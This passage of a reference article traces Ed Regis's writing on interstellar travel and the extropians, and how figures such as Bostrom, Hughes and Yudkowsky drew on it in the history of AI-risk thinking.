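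The two sides are now fairly close on the engineering. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight* (2025) describes a small sail, pushed by a beam from home, that might reach Proxima in 20 years. A sail carries no fuel, so it avoids the exponential problem. But the article also describes such a probe as a long way off and a human crew as nowhere near possible.

### *Starbound*

Regis returned to the subject at book length in *Starbound*, published in Britain in December 2024 and in the United States in 2025. The first chapter, *Origins of the Dream*, opens by calling star travel one of humanity's greatest and grandest dreams. In the last, *The Odds*, he lists physical, biological, psychological, social, financial, ethical and motivational obstacles, and concludes that an attempt would be far more likely to end in tragedy than to succeed. None of the famous designs seems realistic to him, and one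 of them, the Daedalus rocket, was never meant to carry passengers. He reserves the phrase "deep space craziness" for Project Orion, and quotes Freeman Dyson's later admission that its members "really were a bit insane".

In the book he also returns to the ethics of the space ark, the question that started his career. In *The Moral Status of the Trip* (2024), he grants that nobody can predict the fate of the people on board with any certainty, but he doubts the voyage would succeed.

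Reviewers disagreed slightly about how firmly Regis rules out the trip. Library Journal's reviewer took the title's double meaning seriously and thought Regis presented the limits as his own perceptions, without declaring the trip impossible. The extracts that Cambridge University Press reprints are blunter. Richard Dunn of The Times Literary Supplement had "no doubt where he has landed", and Ernest Davis of SIAM News found the argument convincing. Publishers pick flattering extracts, so these are weak evidence of how the book was received generally. The ambiguity seems real but small, since Regis allows that the trip may be possible in principle but expects nobody to make it.

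### Biotechnology and AI

Regis is much friendlier to ambitious biology. With the Harvard geneticist George Church he wrote *Regenesis: How Synthetic Biology Will Reinvent Nature and Ourselves* (2012), and in 2019 he published *Golden Rice: The Imperiled Birth of a GMO Superfood*, about a rice that scientists engineered to supply vitamin A. Even the subtitles are sympathetic. Golden rice passes his test because it is an actual plant with a modest, practical purpose. *Regenesis* fits less easily, because reinventing nature and ourselves is about as grandiose as an aim can be, and the "will" in the subtitle is close to Smith's "inevitable". Regis may not have chosen the subtitle, and Church had his own field to promote, but Regis probably wouldn't have put his name on the book if he objected to ambition as such.

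If Regis has ever given a view on superintelligence or the dangers of AI, it is hard to find. He had an obvious opportunity in 2015, when Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* reports that the question mentioned superintelligence and existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) lists Church, Bostrom and nearly 200 others as contributors, but not Regis. When Edge asked for a "last question" in 2018, Regis asked why reason and evidence are so powerless against superstition and dogma. His portraits of Moravec and Jefferson touch on machine minds, but they date from 1990 and are weak evidence of what he thinks now.

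This application of his test to advanced AI is the reference's own, and Regis may well disagree with it. AI easily meets the first criterion, since the investment and aims are enormous, and plenty of its supporters are infatuated enough to meet the second. The third is less clear. In 2015 DeepMind's founders wrote that reality was "not so extreme" as the doomsday images in the media, which a harsh judge could call minimising. Today leading developers publicise the dangers themselves, much as Kennedy did with Apollo. The complaint that nobody knows the technology is possible doesn't apply to systems people already use, though it has some force against the grander promises about superintelligence. The fourth criterion depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which people disagree about. So AI probably escapes the label, but that is not very reassuring, because Regis designed his test to catch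 people who fool themselves or others about a danger, and developers who describe a danger honestly can still cause it. Unlike Apollo's astronauts, most of the people an AI disaster would harm have not agreed to take the risk.

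## How historians and AI-risk writers use his portraits

Regis's clearest connection to the history of AI risk is his 1994 *Wired* article about the extropians. Max More and another graduate student, who called himself T.O. Morrow, had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, naming it after an invented opposite of entropy. They added an email list in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Later writers take a few facts about the group from the article and use *Great Mambo Chicken* as a source on the scene that preceded the group. The confirmed citations are few, and none is to Regis as an authority on AI.

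### The *Wired* article

The Institute held its first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994. Hughes (2002), a sociologist, writes in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that Regis attended. Moravec gave the keynote, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans, and Drexler was another main speaker. Regis already knew both from his 1990 book. Hughes writes that Regis's resulting article greatly increased the group's visibility.

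McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, reported that the Institute had about 360 paid-up members in March of the following year, with another 500 people checking the mailing list. More admitted that the Institute was only just scraping by. A national newspaper cover was a lot of attention for a group that small. But without a comparable figure from before Regis's article, nobody can say how many of these people came because of him.

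Hughes says this attention also brought critics. In 1996 the *Wired* contributor Paulina Borsook debated More on the magazine's website and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. The writer Mark Dery later accused people like More of "body-loathing" in a book. But Dery had found at least one of them without Regis's help, since he had interviewed Moravec in 1993.

### A check on his accuracy

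In November 2001 members of the list discussed the extropian handshake, which Regis had described. Morrow wrote in *Re: Extropian handshake* (2001) that Regis "got the mechanics largely right" but left out one member's important advice to keep the thumb on the outside. According to Morrow, Regis also missed the words that went with the handshake: "Forward!" as the palms met, "Upward!" as the hands rose and "Outward!" as they parted at the top. More (2001) called Morrow's account "spot-on" and added that anyone feeling especially exuberant could finish with a leap.

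McClellan had independently described much the same thing in 1995, as a cross between a high five and something out of *Star Trek*. A member named Jay Prime Positive tried the version with the leap at a meeting in a Los Angeles apartment, but the ceiling was too low.

A handshake is the sort of detail a reporter might embellish to make people look ridiculous. Seven years later, the movement's two founders complained only that Regis's description of it was incomplete. This is decent evidence that he described what he saw, but much weaker evidence that he explained their ideas properly.

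Morrow wrote of the handshake, "Silly? Very", and recalled that humor played a big role in the early gatherings. The extropians had five official principles, including boundless expansion and dynamic optimism, and some members proposed a sixth, "Earn Fun". Morrow was answering someone who had compared the early movement to a college fraternity, not accusing Regis of missing the joke. But his recollection complicates any reading of Regis's skeptical irony, because if the people in a portrait were already joking, a straight-faced report can make them look more solemn than they were, and readers may credit Regis with irony that was partly theirs. A commenter on The New Atlantis post about *Great Mambo Chicken*, who claimed to have been at the heart of the Southern California scene in the late 1980s, complained only that the book was too serious.

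McClellan's article also helps explain why Regis got on so well with these people. In it, More says that extropian ideas aren't so far out, since they "don't require any new physics to work". Regis had used almost the same rule to choose material for his 1990 book, and most of the visionaries passed because they had already set that standard for themselves.

### What Bostrom and Hughes take from him

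Hughes uses the *Wired* article both for the conference and for More's explanation of why he changed his name. In that explanation, More promises to get better at everything and to become "smarter, fitter, and healthier". Bostrom quotes the same explanation in his history of transhumanism but starts a few words earlier, which suggests that he didn't simply copy it from Hughes. Both historians use the quotation to introduce More and his principles.

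Bostrom's other use of Regis is a single sentence about the 1990 book. He writes that during the 1970s and 1980s, separate groups had formed around life extension, cryonics, space colonies and futurism, and they did not yet share a worldview. Regis "took a humorous look at these proto-transhumanist fringes". Bostrom mentions both people who built rockets in their backyards or experimented with biofeedback machines and psychedelic drugs, and more serious scientists who had "imbibed too deeply of the Californian spirit".

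Steve Bridge had praised the same book for placing cryonics in a wider subculture, whereas Bostrom cites it for its picture of scattered fringe groups. Both descriptions can be right, since one man like Keith Henson can know everybody without the groups forming a movement with a doctrine. Bostrom thinks the Extropy Institute brought the groups together, chiefly on its email list.

Both historians were involved in the movement they wrote about. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to develop a version of transhumanism free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings, and Hughes became its secretary. Such an organisation could conveniently present the eccentrics in Regis's book as what transhumanism used to be. This hardly matters for the facts they borrow from Regis, which are harmless, but it is a reason to treat Hughes's own criticisms of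 the extropians with care.

The remaining uses are minor. The New Atlantis blogger recommends the 1990 book to readers interested in the history and sociology of transhumanism, and around 2010 still considered *Nano* the only good narrative history of how the idea of nanotechnology began. Nanotechnology Now put *Great Mambo Chicken* on a "starter" reading list with Drexler, Moravec and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. The writer Gwern Branwen includes it in his "transhumanism" directory. Enthusiasts kept recommending Regis even though he had given up on extropianism by 2001.

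### What Yudkowsky read

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is probably the best-known person arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile *New Statesman* essay that draws on an early autobiography by Yudkowsky, Watkins (2025) reports that he discovered transhumanism through *Great Mambo Chicken* after he left school. Watkins also reports that he discovered the Singularity, a predicted break in history once machines or enhanced minds exceed human intelligence, through the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

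This may well be true, but it is secondhand, and Watkins is careless about the order of events. He says Yudkowsky's forum Less Wrong was founded before the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was first called. But the forum dates from 2009, and *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel 2000) already described the Institute. Yudkowsky also warns readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This sounds like he is disowning old opinions, and it doesn't mean he was wrong about which books he had read.

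In a later essay, *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky names a different childhood influence, Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which he read at nine. Pournelle was replying to Paul Ehrlich and others who predicted scarcity. The two accounts are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have read Regis a few years later. But if *Great Mambo Chicken* did introduce him to transhumanism, it would explain his early enthusiasm much better than his later fear, because the book made these technologies sound like fun.

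### Who met on the list

In *A double feature on the Extropians*, Tabarrok names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the group's prominent members. He also names the economist Robin Hanson and three men suspected of inventing Bitcoin. Bostrom remembers Hanson and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, as two of the more thoughtful regulars. McClellan ranked Hanson first among the extropian thinkers, and described his theories about what uploading would do to the world and his proposal for a market in which people would bet on ideas.

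Most of these people knew each other only through email. Hughes says that most self-described extropians had never met another in person. Still, some of the contacts lasted. Sandberg and Bostrom worked together on the founding documents of the World Transhumanist Association, and later at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Hanson was a research associate.

Yudkowsky was a subscriber by November 1996. That month, in a message titled *Nanotechnology* (1996), he wrote to someone who had praised the technology in an interview with *Fortune*. He explained that several extropians had talked about introducing this person to the group, but nobody had done it, because "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people". He thought his correspondent understood how nanotechnology might bring material plenty but had overlooked intelligence enhancement, which he considered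 far more powerful.

Yudkowsky also wanted a form letter that would explain such ideas to outsiders. His outline in *Extropian Form Letter* has 15 points, including a "Doomsday faction", the "Gray goo problem" and the "runaway positive feedback" of intelligence amplification. The last point is "History is about to end." When another member replied by explaining the subject and crediting Vinge with the word "Singularity", Yudkowsky answered that he and most likely everyone else on the list already knew this, and that he only wanted help with the packaging.

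Tabarrok was surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk the list had already covered in 1996. The outline is an example, although its runaway process begins with amplified intelligence, which could mean improved human brains as well as machines. Yudkowsky's plan for AI came later. Goertzel, an AI researcher, describes it as "seed AI". Programmers would write a fairly simple program that could modify its own code to make itself smarter, which would make it better at modifying its code. Discussions of this plan on another email list, which Yudkowsky ran, led to the Singularity Institute.

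*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects a 2008 argument between the two men about how fast such a process would go. Both had come to the subject through the extropians list. Yudkowsky thought that a single system might improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected slower progress, spread over many systems and firms.

### How extinction came up

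Hughes reports that when list members raised possible catastrophes, others generally dismissed them as easy to fix or as acceptable given the enormous rewards. Hughes was unsympathetic to the extropians' politics, but Yudkowsky's recollections in *Raised in Technophilia* support his account. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1997 or 1998 his "fellow technophiles" were debating whether molecular nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders. Some thought defence would be easy, and talked about unassailable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. He added that people couldn't even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every one and zero. By the end of the debate he had noticed, for the first time, that the survival of intelligent life was at stake.

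He does not say where this debate took place, though the extropians list is an obvious candidate. His memory also doesn't quite fit the 1996 outline, which already listed grey goo and a doomsday faction. He may have got the date wrong, but more likely he listed human extinction before he believed it could happen, which is close to how he describes it himself.

He then concluded, in what he later considered a serious mistake, that if nanotechnology was so dangerous, people should build AI as fast as possible so that it would arrive first. He had already been planning to build AI quickly, and this gave him another reason. So the milieu probably did distort his thinking, but toward haste. The fear of extinction started as an objection to his friends' optimism, and for some years the optimism prevailed. This fits poorly with the view that the fear was simply the utopian hope in reverse, and better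 with the complaint that people worried about AI helped start the race to build it.

### What the origins prove

Several critics cite the extropian connection in their case against worrying about AI. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* follows Yudkowsky from dropping out of school to the extropian list, where "he had found his people". Watkins places him in the "TESCREAL bundle", a term the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism and extropianism to effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the race to build general AI back through these movements to eugenics. Watkins is more interested in psychology, and thinks Yudkowsky was really writing "about and against death" rather than about AI.

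Insiders had made similar complaints much earlier. Goertzel compared extropianism to a religion because it offered simple certainties to people who found ordinary life confusing. But his main example was a single friend, and he warned against generalising from that case. By December 1996 members of the list were arguing under the heading "Singularity-worship". Yudkowsky replied there that his job was to work on short-term, practical things, and he asked two of his critics what they had done.

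The critics make their strongest case when they ask what such a group was likely to overlook. Hughes cites a poll from early 2002 in which more than 80% of extropians were male and more than half were under 30. In another, 56% of the list members who answered called themselves libertarians or something close to anarchists. When Dery asked Moravec in 1993 what robots would do to society and the economy, Moravec called the question "largely irrelevant", since humans would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. People with this outlook might well think hard about machines that replace humanity while giving almost no thought to workers who lose their jobs. If they then set the agenda for a research field, that omission could last for decades.

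But a lopsided agenda doesn't make the arguments on it false, and the central argument about superintelligence is older than the extropians. In his history, Bostrom credits the statistician I. J. Good with first stating it clearly, in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention humans need ever make. Bostrom's quotation stops there, but the original adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Keeping such a machine under control is the problem AI-risk researchers work on, and Good raised it 23 years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

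Vinge is a second source outside the group. In a 1993 essay, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterward. Hughes treats this essay as the beginning of the Singularity idea, but Branwen's directory lists a 1983 piece by Vinge on the subject. McClellan remarked that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas as the extropians in the 1990s.

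The two lines of descent did cross. If Watkins is right, Yudkowsky got the Singularity from Vinge, and the list gave him people to discuss it with. Without the extropians, Good's argument would still have been in print, but Yudkowsky might not have had an institute devoted to it by 2000. The critics are therefore right that the group mattered a great deal to the history of the field. But the extropians' clothes, interest in cryonics and behavior at a conference in Sunnyvale have no bearing on whether Good was right. His argument could fail if each improvement in intelligence turned out to be much harder than the one before, and Hanson's doubts about speed were partly of this kind.

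The origins of a belief do matter to a reader who can't judge the argument and has to rely on other people's opinions. Suppose you give some catastrophe a 10% chance, and then learn that a group expects it. A group that loves dramatic futures might have a 90% chance of expecting the catastrophe if it were coming and an 80% chance if it weren't, so its opinion should raise your estimate only to about 11%. For a group that badly wants the technology to succeed, those chances might be 50% and 5%, and your estimate should rise to about 53%.

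The extropians of the 1990s look more like the second group, at least by Hughes's account of how they treated risks. It was therefore more significant when one of them became frightened than it is when people who have built careers around the danger agree today. Regis's portraits are useful evidence here because they show how much his subjects wanted these technologies to work.
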